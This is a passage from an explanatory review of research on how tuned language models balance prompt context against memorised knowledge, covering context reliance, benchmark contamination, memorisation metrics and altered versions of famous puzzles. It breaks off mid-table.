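Goyal and colleagues tested whether the fall occurs because a model learns more facts during tuning and then repeats them. They used questions about capital cities, with passages that named a false capital, such as Lyon for France. About 5% of the Alpaca examples mentioned a country or its capital. Removing those examples did not prevent the fall, so the model was relying more on its memory even for facts that tuning had not covered.

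To test whether the fall came from having too few examples with a passage, the researchers tuned Llama 2 on only the Alpaca instructions that include one, about 30% of the total. Its reliance on the prompt still rose and then fell. The same happened when they tuned it on SQuAD, where every passage contains the answer word for word.

The effect of tuning depended on whether the model needed the passage to answer the training questions. For example, one question might ask which instrument Einstein played and another which instrument someone called Emmy played, each with a passage that gives the answer as the violin. A model may be able to answer the first without the passage, but it needs the passage to answer the second. Goyal and colleagues call examples of the second kind context-critical. To find them, they measured how well the model could predict each response without the passage, then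 dropped the 25% of examples with the most predictable responses. When they tuned Llama 2 on the rest of Alpaca, its reliance on the prompt barely fell. On SQuAD, the same filter stopped the fall completely.

Filtering also shrinks the training set, and the model tuned on filtered Alpaca did worse on the standard benchmarks. But keeping only the instructions with passages also removed about 70% of Alpaca and didn't prevent the fall, so a smaller dataset can't be the whole explanation.

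### How easy examples come to dominate

Examples that a model can answer from memory are present from the start of tuning, so there has to be a reason why they don't reduce its reliance on the prompt straight away. Goyal and colleagues give one for a transformer with a single layer and a single attention head. Its input has three parts, a context c, a subject s and a relation r, as in "Bangkok, Thailand, capital". The score it gives to a possible answer a is, in simplified notation,

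score(a) = σ_c · v_c(a) + σ_s · v_s(a) + σ_r · v_r(a)

The σ terms are attention weights, which add up to 1. v_c(a) measures how strongly the context points to answer a, and v_s(a) measures how strongly the subject does, based on what the model learned in pretraining. In a context-critical example, v_s(a) is the same for every answer, so only attention to the context helps. If the model learned the fact in pretraining, the theory assumes that the subject points to the answer more strongly than the context does, so moving attention to the subject lowers the loss.

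The loss for one example is −log p, where p is the probability of the correct answer. If the score of that answer changes slightly, the loss changes at a rate of

∂(−log p) / ∂ score(correct answer) = −(1 − p)

An example therefore has a strong influence on training while the model gets it wrong and a weak one once the model gets it right. Suppose p starts at 0.1 for context-critical examples and 0.8 for known facts. The factor 1 − p is then 0.9 for the first group and 0.2 for the second, so attention moves towards the context. Once p has reached 0.95 for the context-critical examples, their factor is only 0.05. If p for the known facts is still 0.8, their factor is now four times as large, and attention moves back towards the subject. (These numbers are only an illustration.)

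Goyal and colleagues prove that this reversal happens under certain assumptions, including that context-critical examples are at least as numerous as the others and that only the attention weights change. Under these assumptions, the first training step raises attention to the context, and the second lowers it. When the context conflicts with what the model memorised, the context answer's share of the two answers' combined probability, which is one minus the memorisation ratio, also rises and then falls. The proof doesn't determine whether this share ends up above or below where it started.

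In the same setting, adding pure recall questions, which have no context, makes the problem worse because it increases the push towards the subject. Letting the model change what it stores also makes the problem worse, because the model starts to memorise the answers to the context-critical examples, which gradually turns them into known facts.

The proof covers only two steps of a one-layer model, which is far simpler than Llama 2, but the filtering results match its prediction. Llama 2's average attention to the context also rose and then fell while the researchers tuned it on Alpaca. They draw no causal conclusion from this, because in a deep network, information from the context spreads to other positions, and the model may also get that information by attending to those positions.

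### When the model overlooks the user's text

Tuned models can make less use of the prompt than untuned ones, even when it contradicts no known fact. *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) compared eight open models from five families before and after their developers tuned them. Each model had to retrieve a sentence about eating a sandwich in Dolores Park from a long, unrelated text. Most made more errors after tuning.

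Much of the loss came from the chat template, the markers that label text as the user's or the assistant's. Llama 2 13B Chat recovered 92.1% of the expected keywords with the template and 95.8% without it, so the model could still find the sentence but was less likely to do so with the markers. With the template, the models' attention also shifted from the user's text toward the assistant's.

Wang and colleagues then manually increased the same model's attention to the user's text, which raised its score from 92.1% to 93.8%. But its score on DROP, which requires calculations over a passage, fell from 46.2% to 45.8%. The small recovery suggests that attention is at most part of the problem.

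Their explanation resembles the one for the rise and fall. Many responses in the training data don't depend on the user's text, so the model learns to give that text less weight. To find the responses that do depend on it, they used a small instruction-tuned model. For each word of a response, they added up the attention from each head in one middle layer to the user's text and kept the largest total. They then averaged these totals over the response to get its score. Only 10% of the instructions in ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with chatbots, had a response that scored above 0.6. In two other datasets, the shares were 18% and 23%.

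As a remedy, they added an indicator token to those instructions during tuning, so that the model could learn one behavior for instructions with the token and another for those without it. At test time, they added the token to every question. The score on SQuAD improved in all nine combinations of three models and three datasets, by 0.2 to 2.9 points. Results on the hidden sentence varied more. Llama 2 7B improved from 33.8% to 70.1% after tuning on ShareGPT, but dropped from 98.5% to 97.3% after tuning on UltraChat.

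On MT-Bench, a test of general conversation scored by GPT-4 out of 10, six of the nine models improved or kept the same score with the token, but Llama 2 7B tuned on ShareGPT fell from 6.5 to 5.7. Wang and colleagues note that models may also associate the token with the style of the examples that contain it, which seems most likely when those examples are rare, as in ShareGPT.

They did not test the token on text that contradicts a known fact, so it is unclear whether it would help with the Herat question. The token also leaves the user to decide when the text should matter. *Dancing in Chains* (2024) instead trained Vicuna 7B, an early open chatbot, only on tasks that depend on the text. The model's answers became more faithful to the passages, but its score for following instructions fell by 37.9%.

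### Short false statements and longer passages

How the false information is presented can matter more than whether the model has been tuned. In *Rewired or Gated?*, Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026) compared the base and tuned versions of three small open models, using facts about sports, languages, company headquarters and capitals. They presented each falsehood in two ways.

The short form states the false claim once and then starts the same sentence again: "Lionel Messi plays the sport of basketball. Lionel Messi plays the sport of". The longer form adds invented support, such as a statement that Messi was drafted into the NBA. The table shows how often each model gave the false answer from the prompt.

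| Model | Short form, base | Short form, tuned | Longer passage, base | Longer passage, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.5% | 26.3% | 98.3% | 95.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 64.5% | 22.0% | 100.0% | 87.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 87.0% | 36.9% | 99.7% | 99.2% |

On the short form, the tuned models gave the false answer 41 to 50 points less often than the base models. Some of their other replies matched neither answer. With the longer passage, the difference between base and tuned models almost disappeared.

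Pandere and colleagues gave both versions the same text, without a chat template. Tuned models therefore move towards stored knowledge even without chat markers, so the template effect found by Wang and colleagues can't explain this result.

Pandere and colleagues argue that rejecting the short statement is sensible because it is false, comes with no evidence, and contradicts what the model has good reason to believe. Rejecting it would also protect a system that reads web pages from a planted one-line falsehood. But the model may also reject a true update stated just as briefly, such as news that a company has moved its headquarters.

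The argument is reasonable for the short form, but the results with longer passages weaken the idea that tuned models judge evidence well. One passage claims that Tokyo is the capital of Russia and cites the Russian government's website and a royal palace in Tokyo. The passage is no more credible than the bare claim, yet tuned models accepted passages like it around 90% of the time or more, so adding a few sentences to a false claim is usually enough to mislead them.

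The two forms differ in more than their evidence. The longer passages repeat the false answer three to five times and end with an explicit question, whereas the short form ends in the middle of a repeated sentence. A base model can complete that sentence by copying the pattern, without doing anything like accepting a claim. Tuning may therefore work partly by making the model less likely to repeat text, and some of the effect of the longer passages may come from the repetition or the question.

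The results are also hard to combine with those of Goyal and colleagues, whose passages about world events were coherent too. Reliance on those passages still fell during tuning, but only after rising to a peak. At the end of tuning on TULU, Llama 2's average reliance was close to its starting value, so comparing only the base and finished models would have shown almost no change.

### Rewired or gated

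Tuning could have changed the models' behaviour by building a new mechanism for choosing between the prompt and stored knowledge, which Pandere and colleagues call rewiring. Or it could have kept the old mechanism and changed how much influence its parts have, which they call gating. Earlier work had traced the choice to a small number of attention heads in the later layers. Context heads promote the answer in the prompt, memory heads promote the stored answer, and many heads do some of both.

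To find the important heads, the researchers estimated how much a small change in each head's output would shift the model's preference between the two answers. They then compared the top-ranked heads of the base and tuned versions with the Jaccard index:

J = number of heads in both sets / number of heads in either set

If two sets of ten heads have nine in common, J is 9/11, or 0.82. Before running the comparison, the researchers decided that an overlap above 0.6 would count as high and one below 0.3 as low. High overlap with a large change in behaviour would mean gating, and low overlap would mean rewiring.

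The average overlap was 0.74 for Llama, 0.82 for Gemma and 0.60 for Qwen, while two random sets of ten would usually have nothing in common. Qwen's result is right at the threshold, and the overlap for its memory heads alone was only 0.54. But no model came close to the 0.3 that would suggest rewiring.

The connections between heads were less stable. Among the 50 most important connections, the overlap was 0.61 for Llama, 0.54 for Gemma and 0.39 for Qwen. These figures depend on how many connections are counted. The overlap reached 0.67 in all three models for the top ten connections, but did not exceed 0.47 in any of them for the top thousand. So there is good evidence that tuning kept the same heads, but it is uncertain whether it kept the connections in Qwen and Gemma.

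An important head might correlate with the model's choice without influencing it, so the researchers also tested the effect of suppressing heads. Suppressing five context heads in the base models lowered the rate at which they gave the prompt's answer by 83 points for Gemma, 41 for Qwen and 31 for Llama. In the tuned models, the rate fell by 34, 12 and 10 points, partly because these models already gave that answer less often. Suppressing five random heads from the later layers changed the rate by three points or less on average. Suppressing memory heads raised the rate, but by less than suppressing context heads lowered it.

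If tuning only changes the balance between existing heads, a tuned model that gives the stored answer can still use the contradicting text. The near-perfect scores with longer passages are more direct evidence of this. Pandere and colleagues also expect methods for steering these heads, developed on base models, to work on tuned ones. They tested only models with three to four billion weights and only single-token answers. For Llama and Qwen, 70% of the questions were about athletes.

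### Selective override

The prompt shouldn't override all of a model's stored facts, either. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?* (Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder, 2025) illustrates this with the question about Paris and Italy. To answer it, a model has to set aside the stored fact that Paris is in France but still use the stored fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. Selective override is the ability to set aside the stored facts that a premise changes and keep using the rest, including all of them when the premise is irrelevant.

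Three questions show how this differs from two simpler habits:

| Question | Correct answer | Answer if the model ignores the premise | Answer if it repeats the premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| If Paris were in Spain, what language would people speak there? | Spanish | French | Spain |
| If Paris were in Italy, in which country would the Eiffel Tower stand? | Italy | France | Italy |
| If New York were in Canada, in which country would the Eiffel Tower stand? | France | France | Canada |

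Each habit produces the right answer to one of the three questions. A model that just repeats the last place named in the premise would get a perfect score on a test that contained only questions like the second.

Yamin and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on an artificial network of facts until the models could combine two known facts to answer questions they had not seen. They then fine-tuned the models on equal numbers of the three types of question in the table, with invented entities in place of cities. The models quickly learned to repeat the entity in the premise, and later learned to combine a premise with stored facts. They never did well when the premise was irrelevant, even though a third of the fine-tuning questions were of that type.

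Ordinary forgetting does not explain this result, because when the researchers fine-tuned the same kind of model to write out the two steps behind a normal factual answer, it reached 100% on the test. A small transformer can also learn the skill. When the counterfactual questions were in the training data from the start, accuracy approached 100% even on the hardest of the three types. It therefore seems to matter whether a model learns to handle changed premises while it is storing facts or only afterwards.

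Large deployed models erred in the other direction. Yamin and colleagues gave GPT-4o and GPT-5, two OpenAI models since superseded, yes-or-no questions about cause and effect, each with a premise to assume. When the premise agreed with common knowledge, the models were right at least 90% of the time. When it added something new, such as rain causing a boy to eat vegetables, accuracy was between 60% and 75%. When it contradicted common knowledge, accuracy fell to about 50%, no better than guessing. GPT-5 was almost perfect when the premise was irrelevant, as one would expect of a model that relies on common knowledge.

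Fine-tuning GPT-4o on 160 worked examples raised its accuracy on new information to about 90%, but helped only slightly with contradictions. Some of the contradiction questions are debatable, so the low score may reflect unclear questions as well as a failure to accept the premise. One question asks the model to assume that heavy rain makes deserts expand, then asks whether heavy rain helps cacti grow. The intended answer is yes, because deserts suit cacti, but a careful reader might doubt that the cacti would survive the rain.

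Yamin and colleagues suggest that the large models fall back on stored facts because their developers trained them to be factually accurate, whereas the small transformers had no such training. They did not test this on the large models, but it fits the comparison of base and tuned models, where tuning made short false statements much less effective. However, training a model to reject false claims does not necessarily teach it to recognise a supposition, which it needs to do when a question begins with "if".

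## Problems known to have been in the training data

A model that still names Kabul as the Afghan capital after reading a passage that says the capital has moved to Herat must have learned the original answer in training. Outsiders usually can't tell whether a model has seen a particular maths problem or logic puzzle before, and they can only presume that it has seen the famous puzzles. Some researchers remove this doubt by training a model on chosen problems or by measuring how much of a problem it can recite. They can then test directly whether the model is recalling a specific problem.

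### Knights and knaves

Everyone in a knights-and-knaves puzzle is either a knight, who always tells the truth, or a knave, who always lies. The task is to work out who is which:

> Ann states that Bob is a knave. Bob states that Ann is a knight and that he is a knight too.

If Ann were a knave, her statement would be false and Bob would be a knight. But then Bob's statement would be true, which would make Ann a knight, a contradiction. So Ann is a knight and Bob is a knave. If Bob's statement is changed to "Ann is a knave or I am a knave", Ann's statement still means that exactly one of them is a knave. Bob's new statement is therefore true, so he is the knight and Ann is the knave.

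Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, generated such puzzles for two to eight people. Their program could replace one statement, or part of one, and check that the solution had changed. They fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3 8B for 50 epochs and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini for five, using 1,000 puzzles for most group sizes, and kept others for testing. Both models were weak at the task before fine-tuning, whereas OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before it answers, solved 86% of the eight-person puzzles without any.

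Their memorisation score combines accuracy with inconsistency after an edit:

LiMem = Acc · (1 − CR)

Acc is the share of puzzles the model solves, and CR, the consistency ratio, is the share of those solved puzzles that it still solves after the edit. If a model solves 900 of 1,000 training puzzles and 450 of those 900 after the edit, its score is 0.9 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.45. With one edit per puzzle, CR is the same as CFR, and the score equals Acc minus CC.

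Despite its name, the score doesn't show memorisation by itself. COCONUT at epoch 48 would score (391 − 65) / 405, or 0.80, on questions it had never seen. The score becomes informative when researchers compare training puzzles with new ones. It reached about 0.5 for the eight-person training puzzles. After an edit, the fine-tuned models also generally lost a larger share of their correct answers on training puzzles than on new ones. This larger loss is better evidence of item recall than the score, because the score also rises with accuracy.

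Rewording a puzzle hurt performance less than changing its logic, so the models had not simply stored strings of text. The exception was a rewording that defined knights as liars and knaves as truthful. Accuracy fell almost to zero, and Llama's score was about 0.8. Xie and colleagues suspect that the models associate knights with honesty. But knights told the truth in every training puzzle, so the models may have learned that as a fixed rule during fine-tuning.

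### Better at new puzzles too

As fine-tuning continued, the memorisation score and accuracy on new puzzles both rose, while the models failed on a smaller share of their solved training puzzles after an edit. The score can rise while this share falls because accuracy rises faster. For example, a checkpoint that solves 300 of 1,000 puzzles and fails on 240 of those 300 after an edit scores only 0.24, although it is less consistent than the model that scored 0.45. Judged by the share of solved puzzles they failed after an edit, the models moved towards following edits, whereas COCONUT moved away from it.

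Some of what the models learned clearly carried over to new puzzles. Xie and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on 10,000 eight-person puzzles with answers but no reasoning steps. The model then solved 52% of new eight-person puzzles, up from almost none. An eight-person puzzle has 256 possible answers, so guessing can't explain this. Training on one group size usually improved results on the others.

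The researchers also trained models only on wrong answers. For each puzzle, they chose a random number of people, at least one, and gave them the opposite roles in the answer. Llama 3 8B still became better at new puzzles, which it could not have done by recalling those answers. Xie and colleagues suggest that it learned from the roles that were still correct. This explanation seems incomplete because, if every number of changes was equally likely, an average of three of the five roles in a five-person answer were wrong.

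GPT-4o-mini did not repeat the result. When all its five-person training answers were wrong, it did not improve and got worse at easier puzzles. It improved when at most half were wrong. The safer conclusion is that a model can learn a general method from data with many errors.

### Stored errors on top of a general method

In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) studied how a model stores wrong answers. They trained a four-layer transformer from scratch on 40,000 additions of four-digit numbers. In 5% of the examples, they replaced the sum with a random number that differed from the true sum in every digit, for example 7143 instead of 5485 for 3012 + 2473. Correct addition can't produce these sums, so a model that gives them must have stored them.

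The model learned to add before it learned the wrong sums in its training data. The researchers scored the first digit of each answer. After 4,000 training steps, the model got this digit right for nearly all the mislabelled problems, although it had only seen them with wrong sums. After about step 5,000, it began to give the wrong digits instead. By the end of training, it reproduced nearly all the wrong digits and still answered new problems almost perfectly.

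The correct answer was still present in the model's calculations. Du and colleagues converted the hidden state after each layer into a digit, as if the model had to answer at that point. At an intermediate layer, the digit was correct for about half of the mislabelled problems and matched the stored wrong digit for about 10%. At the final layer, it matched the stored wrong digit almost every time.

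A second task showed that stored wrong answers can depend on the reasoning that leads to the correct answer. The questions had the form "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?", so a model must first work out that Adam's mentor is Drew to answer correctly. In principle, it could give a stored wrong name based on the wording alone. But when the researchers removed the information about Drew from the hidden states, the model also became much less likely to give the stored wrong name. The effect was smaller than on new questions with correct answers.

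So memorising an answer doesn't necessarily replace the general method. Du and colleagues warn that removing memorised answers could damage reasoning, because the two share parts of the network. They also suggest why small changes to a problem can disrupt recall: if the stored answer fails to appear, the result of the general method is still available. A model that has memorised the original answer may therefore keep it or follow the edit.

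This may depend on the training data. Because 95% of the sums were correct, the model had to add to do well on most problems. On ProsQA, a shortcut that works for nearly all the training questions could let a model answer without tracing the chain. Du and colleagues got similar results when 2% and 10% of the answers were wrong, but they expect the general method to fail if that share becomes high enough.

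Zhang and Emami (2026), in *Memory Dial*, varied the pressure to memorise while keeping exposure the same. They added 50 items from each of five benchmarks to the training data and kept 950 per benchmark out of it. Their loss mixes the usual one with a version that penalises a lack of confidence more heavily:

L = (1 − α) · L_standard + α · L_sharpened

As Zhang and Emami raised α from 0 to 1, accuracy on the added items rose in all 30 combinations of model and benchmark, by about 21 points on average for the largest model. Accuracy on the other items stayed roughly stable, so better recall did little harm to performance on new questions but did not improve it, whereas fine-tuning on the puzzles had. This comparison of seen and unseen items does not show whether the models would keep their original answers after a question is edited.

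### Does reinforcement learning memorise less?

The experiments so far used ordinary supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns to reproduce answers that researchers give it. In reinforcement learning (RL), a model writes its own answers, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. For maths and logic, a program can check the final answer and assign the reward. Researchers often sum up the difference as "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes".

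*Logic-RL* (2025) supports this view using the same memorisation score. It compares reinforcement learning with fine-tuning on correct sampled solutions. With fine-tuning, the score on training puzzles rose quickly while accuracy on new ones improved only slightly. With reinforcement learning, accuracy on new puzzles rose more, and the memorisation score barely increased or even fell.

However, the difference may lie partly in the data. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) examines fine-tuning on tasks whose rules never change, including a card game in which jacks, queens and kings always count as 10. Early in training, the models followed instructions that gave these cards other values, but they soon counted them as 10 regardless of the instructions. The models had shifted from following to retention, though they retained a rule rather than the answer to a particular deal. *Rethinking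 "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) proves for a simplified model that fine-tuning also generalises to a new mix of problems, provided the training data gave enough weight to the methods those problems need.

*Logic-RL* followed altered problems across the checkpoints of a reinforcement-learning run, and no study from 2026 appears to have done the same. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) comes close by tracking the same 150 problems over eleven checkpoints. The model's correct solutions covered 18% of the workable kinds of opening step before training, 54% at step 50, and 25% by step 275. At the end, the model failed to solve 33 of the 91 problems it had solved at step 50, even with up to 2,048 attempts at each. A model with fewer ways to start a problem might be more likely to use an old method on an edited version, but this is untested.

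### Random rewards and recited problems

Reinforcement learning can also bring out answers that a model stored much earlier. Several groups found that Qwen2.5, a family of open models from Alibaba, improved at maths even when the rewards were random or favoured wrong answers. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (*Reasoning or Memorization?*, 2025) suspected that the models had already seen the test problems. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and let it continue from there.

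| Test and model | Rest of the problem completed word for word | Correct answer given |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 54.6% | 53.6% |
| MATH-500, Llama 3.1 8B | 3.8% | 2.4% |
| LiveMathBench, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.0% | 2.0% |
| LiveMathBench, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0% | 1.0% |

Qwen2.5 could finish MATH-500 problems word for word, but none of the problems in a version of LiveMathBench that came out after the model did. Mathematical skill alone can't explain this difference, so Qwen2.5 had almost certainly seen many of the MATH-500 problems in training.

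Random rewards raised Qwen's accuracy on MATH-500, but barely changed Llama's or lowered it. To test whether the gain would carry over, Wu and colleagues generated arithmetic problems that neither model could have seen. On these, correct rewards steadily improved performance, random rewards gave unstable results with no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined performance.

One explanation for the effect of random rewards is a limit on how far training can move a token's probability in one update. Random rewards alone don't push probabilities in a consistent direction, but the limit can, because training pushes a token's probability back up if it has fallen by more than 20% and back down if it has risen by more than 20%. A token that starts at 0.85 can only get the upward push, because the downward push would apply only above 0.85 × 1.2 = 1.02, and a probability can't exceed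 1. A token that starts at 0.5 can pass either limit, so it gets no consistent push. Memorised answers tend to consist of high-probability tokens, so random rewards would strengthen them.

The failure of random rewards on arithmetic is much weaker evidence of contamination than the recitation test, for two reasons. First, much of the gain on MATH-500 came from the model getting used to the chat template, since the untrained Qwen model did considerably better without it. Second, besides being unseen, the new problems differed from competition problems because they were pure arithmetic, often with long decimals in the answer, and the reward depended on how close the answer was.

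### Which parts of the model retrieve the answers

In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for the components behind these gains. They found signs of contamination in Qwen2.5-Math and the later Qwen3, but not in Llama 3.1 or OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. During training on wrong rewards, Qwen2.5-Math became better at predicting the MATH-500 answers but worse at predicting the full text, including the questions. Llama and OLMo became worse at both. On LiveMathBench, Qwen's accuracy rose only slightly, and it improved on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random. This suggests the gain came more from better formatting than from recall.

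To locate the stored answers, Yan and colleagues treated a question as leaked if the model's answer changed from wrong to right during training. They then copied internal activations between the original and trained models and measured how much accuracy this recovered. The feed-forward parts mattered more than attention. They identified layers 18 to 20 as the "anchor", which triggers retrieval, and layers 21 and 22 as "adapters", which reshape the signal for the rest of the network.

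Restoring the original feed-forward weights in the anchor layers lowered accuracy from 98% to 86% on leaked MATH-500 questions and from 88% to 72% on leaked questions from MinervaMath, another maths test. Doing the same to the adapters lowered accuracy by 6 and 10 points, respectively. Accuracy on LiveMathBench did not change in these experiments, so the layers were not necessary for mathematics in general.

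These layers are probably only part of the mechanism. When Yan and colleagues kept the trained weights in layers 18 to 22 and restored the original weights elsewhere, accuracy on the leaked MinervaMath questions was 46%, below the original model's 50%. The way they chose the leaked questions is also a weakness, because a question can change from wrong to right when the model formats its answer better. The original model solved 78% of the leaked MATH-500 questions in the reset tests, even though it was supposed to have got them wrong.

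In another test, researchers weakened selected neurons in layer 19 only when a probe detected signs of leakage. The probe responded to 79 of 128 MATH-500 questions on which the model's answer had changed from wrong to right, and the intervention made 19 of the 128 answers wrong again. There is good reason to think the model depended on recall for those 19. The other 109 correct answers may have come from memories stored elsewhere or from calculation.

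### Contaminating a model on purpose

Developers rarely publish all of a model's training data, so when a model recites one problem, researchers can't be sure what that reveals about whether other problems were in the data. Park, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Contamination Detection for VLMs Using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbations*, avoided this uncertainty by training vision-language models, which answer questions about images, on test items for one to three epochs. They then kept each question but changed the image so that another option became correct. For example, a 35 on a speed-limit sign might become a 45.

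An image generator made most of the new images, and people removed those with no clear answer. This left 440 of the 765 items in the RealWorldQA benchmark and just under 500 of the 1,500 in MMStar. For a third benchmark, NaturalBench, the researchers used existing pairs of real photographs with different correct answers. The table shows two of the models before and after three epochs of training on the test items.

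| Model and benchmark | Accuracy on original items | Accuracy on altered items | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B, clean, MMStar | 62.02% | 78.18% | +16.16 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, contaminated, MMStar | 98.99% | 55.96% | −43.03 |
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B, clean, NaturalBench | 65.63% | 65.89% | +0.26 |
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B, contaminated, NaturalBench | 98.63% | 53.05% | −45.58 |

The clean models did as well or better on the altered items, so greater difficulty doesn't explain why the contaminated models' scores fell by up to about 45 points. On MMStar, the altered items were easier, probably because the generated images made the important detail more prominent.

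Most of the drop on NaturalBench came from a higher score on the originals. The contaminated LLaVA model scored 33 points above the clean one on the photographs it had trained on, but only 13 points below it on the altered ones. On MMStar, the contaminated Qwen2-VL model scored 37 points above the clean one on the originals and 22 points below it on the altered items. A model that had stored the original answers without losing any ability on altered images would show a large drop too, because its first score was inflated. The lower scores on altered items are better evidence that training on the test made the models worse at using the new image, though they don't show how many of the wrong answers were the stored ones.

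The signal was much weaker when the model had less exposure to the test items. Park and colleagues mixed RealWorldQA into about 665,000 other training examples and trained LLaVA once on the mixture. It scored 51.82% on the original items, no higher than the clean model's 52.05%. On the altered items, it scored 50.00%, while the clean model scored 56.36%. The researchers count any fall from original to altered items as a sign of contamination, but this fall was eight images out of 440, which could easily be chance.

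## Altered versions of well-known problems

Large commercial models have almost certainly seen famous puzzles and standard school exercises in training, so several groups have changed such problems to test whether the models solve the new version or give the answer to the original.

### What a retained answer looks like

In a classic puzzle, one ant stands on each corner of a triangle. Each ant picks a direction at random and walks along the edges. What is the probability that any of them collide? They avoid each other only if all three go the same way round, which happens in two of the eight possible combinations, so the answer is 3/4. *PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) changes one sentence to "All the ants randomly pick the clockwise direction". The ants now never meet head-on, so the answer becomes 0.

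Models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all answered 3/4. One assumed that each ant was equally likely to go clockwise or counter-clockwise, which is the premise the edit had removed. Another explicitly read "randomly pick the clockwise direction" as "randomly pick a direction". Both then solved the original puzzle correctly. The second model's reading isn't absurd, because the word "randomly" makes the edited sentence odd.

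In another puzzle, a condemned man must choose between a room of fire, a room of armed killers and a room of lions that haven't eaten in three years. The lions are the safe choice because they must have starved to death. When the edit changed three years to three days, the models still chose the lions, claiming they would be dead or harmless after three days without food. The reference answer is the room with the fire, apparently because the edited puzzle mentions a fireplace, but that answer is debatable. A wrong answer here is therefore weak evidence by itself, but the false claim about lions shows that the models' answer came from the original puzzle.

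### Changing the rules of a whole task

*Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023), an early study of deployed models, changed the rules of whole tasks instead of single problems. In each of 11 tasks, it altered an assumption that people normally leave unstated. One task was to add two-digit numbers in base 9, where a column carries at nine instead of ten. The sum 35 + 27 is 62 in ordinary arithmetic but 63 in base 9, so the answer shows which base the model used. Other tasks used a version of the Python programming language that counts list items from 1 instead of 0, or a chessboard with the knights and bishops swapped.

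A model could fail such a task just because it doesn't understand the new rule, so the researchers also asked a simpler question about the rule itself, such as which number comes after a given number in base 9. GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM-2, all now several generations old, did better than chance on most of the altered tasks but consistently worse than on the ordinary versions. Wu and colleagues concluded that the models had some general skill but also relied on procedures that work only under the usual assumptions. Relying on such procedures is closer to template recall than to item recall.

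### Small changes to simple problems

Two cars start 300 km apart and drive towards each other at 60 and 70 km/h. They meet after 300/130 hours, or about 2 hours and 18 minutes. If they drive away from each other instead, they never meet. OpenAI's o1 got this altered version wrong.

The cars come from RoR-Bench, a set of problem pairs in Chinese. Yan, Xu and colleagues built it with 17 annotators for *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025). The annotators collected simple problems from the internet, mostly brain teasers and children's puzzles, and changed a few words so that the old method no longer worked. Changing only the numbers did not count, because models already handle new numbers well. The set has 158 pairs of text problems and 57 pairs with images.

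On the text problems, o1 solved 86.1% of the originals and 29.9% of the edited versions. DeepSeek-R1, a long-reasoning model, solved 86.5% and 22.7%. Accuracy fell by an average of 52 percentage points across all the models. o1 can't have solved both versions of more than 29.9% of the problems, so its CFR was at most 29.9/86.1, or 0.35.

Part of the drop comes from 32 edited problems that have no solution, which a model has to reject instead of answering. o1 scored highest on these, at 13.75%, and DeepSeek-R1 scored 3%. Without them, o1 would still have scored only about 34% on the edited problems.

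Many of the image problems use well-known optical illusions. GPT-4o's score fell from 87.0% on the original questions to 14.7% on the edited ones, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 63.2% to 38.2%. Yan and colleagues noticed that the OpenAI models with the largest drops were much more likely to identify the famous effect behind an image. Recognizing the effect probably helped them on the original question and misled them on the edited one.

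An edit can also make a hard puzzle trivial. Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, did this to 97 well-known puzzles and called the results "unpuzzles". In one of the original puzzles, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two chameleons of different colours meet, both turn into the third colour, and the question is whether they can all end up the same colour. Each meeting changes the difference between any two colour counts by 0 or 3. For all the chameleons to match, two of the counts must be zero, so the difference between them must also be zero. The starting differences are 2, 2 and 4, and none can reach zero in steps of 3, so the answer is no.

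The unpuzzle, an easy version of the original puzzle, changes the number of purple chameleons from 13 to 15. Each purple chameleon can now meet a yellow one and both turn maroon, so all the chameleons can end up the same color and the answer is yes. The models did well on the hard originals but poorly on the easy versions, where they often reused steps from the solution to the hard puzzle.

Malek and colleagues also tested whether the models could do the easy reasoning. They moved 64 of the unpuzzles to a new setting while keeping the logic. In one, the chameleons became 31 Spurs fans, 31 Arsenal fans and 49 Chelsea fans, and whenever fans of two different teams meet, they switch to the third. Every model did better on these versions than on the ones that looked like famous puzzles, so at least part of the failure must come from the resemblance. RoR-Bench's scores alone can't support that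 conclusion.

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues made 149 altered versions of 25 puzzles, including the ants and the lions. They report that the best models solved the originals almost perfectly. On the altered versions, OpenAI's o3 scored highest at 59.7%, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 58.4%, and GPT-4o scored 29.5%. They don't report how many errors repeated the famous answer, so o3's retention rate could be anything up to about 40%.

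RoR-Bench tested models from early 2025 or before, and the other two studies tested models from 2025 or before, so their scores are not a guide to how current models perform.

### Riddles without the trick

In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) tested newer models and gave the same questions to people. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday. The trick is that his horse is named Sunday. In the edited version, he rides out on Monday, which needs no trick to explain.

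The researchers edited 30 riddles in this way and gave both versions to nine models, ten times each. The prompt asked for one definitive answer and a one-sentence explanation. They also gave the models the first 40% of each original riddle and asked them to continue it word for word. A similar test had shown that Qwen2.5's training data contained MATH-500 problems. The table shows the averages and the results for four of the models.

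| | Original riddles solved | Edited riddles solved | Originals recited almost word for word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 people | 50.5% | 80.5% | not tested |
| Nine models, average | 84.9% | 50.7% | 25% |
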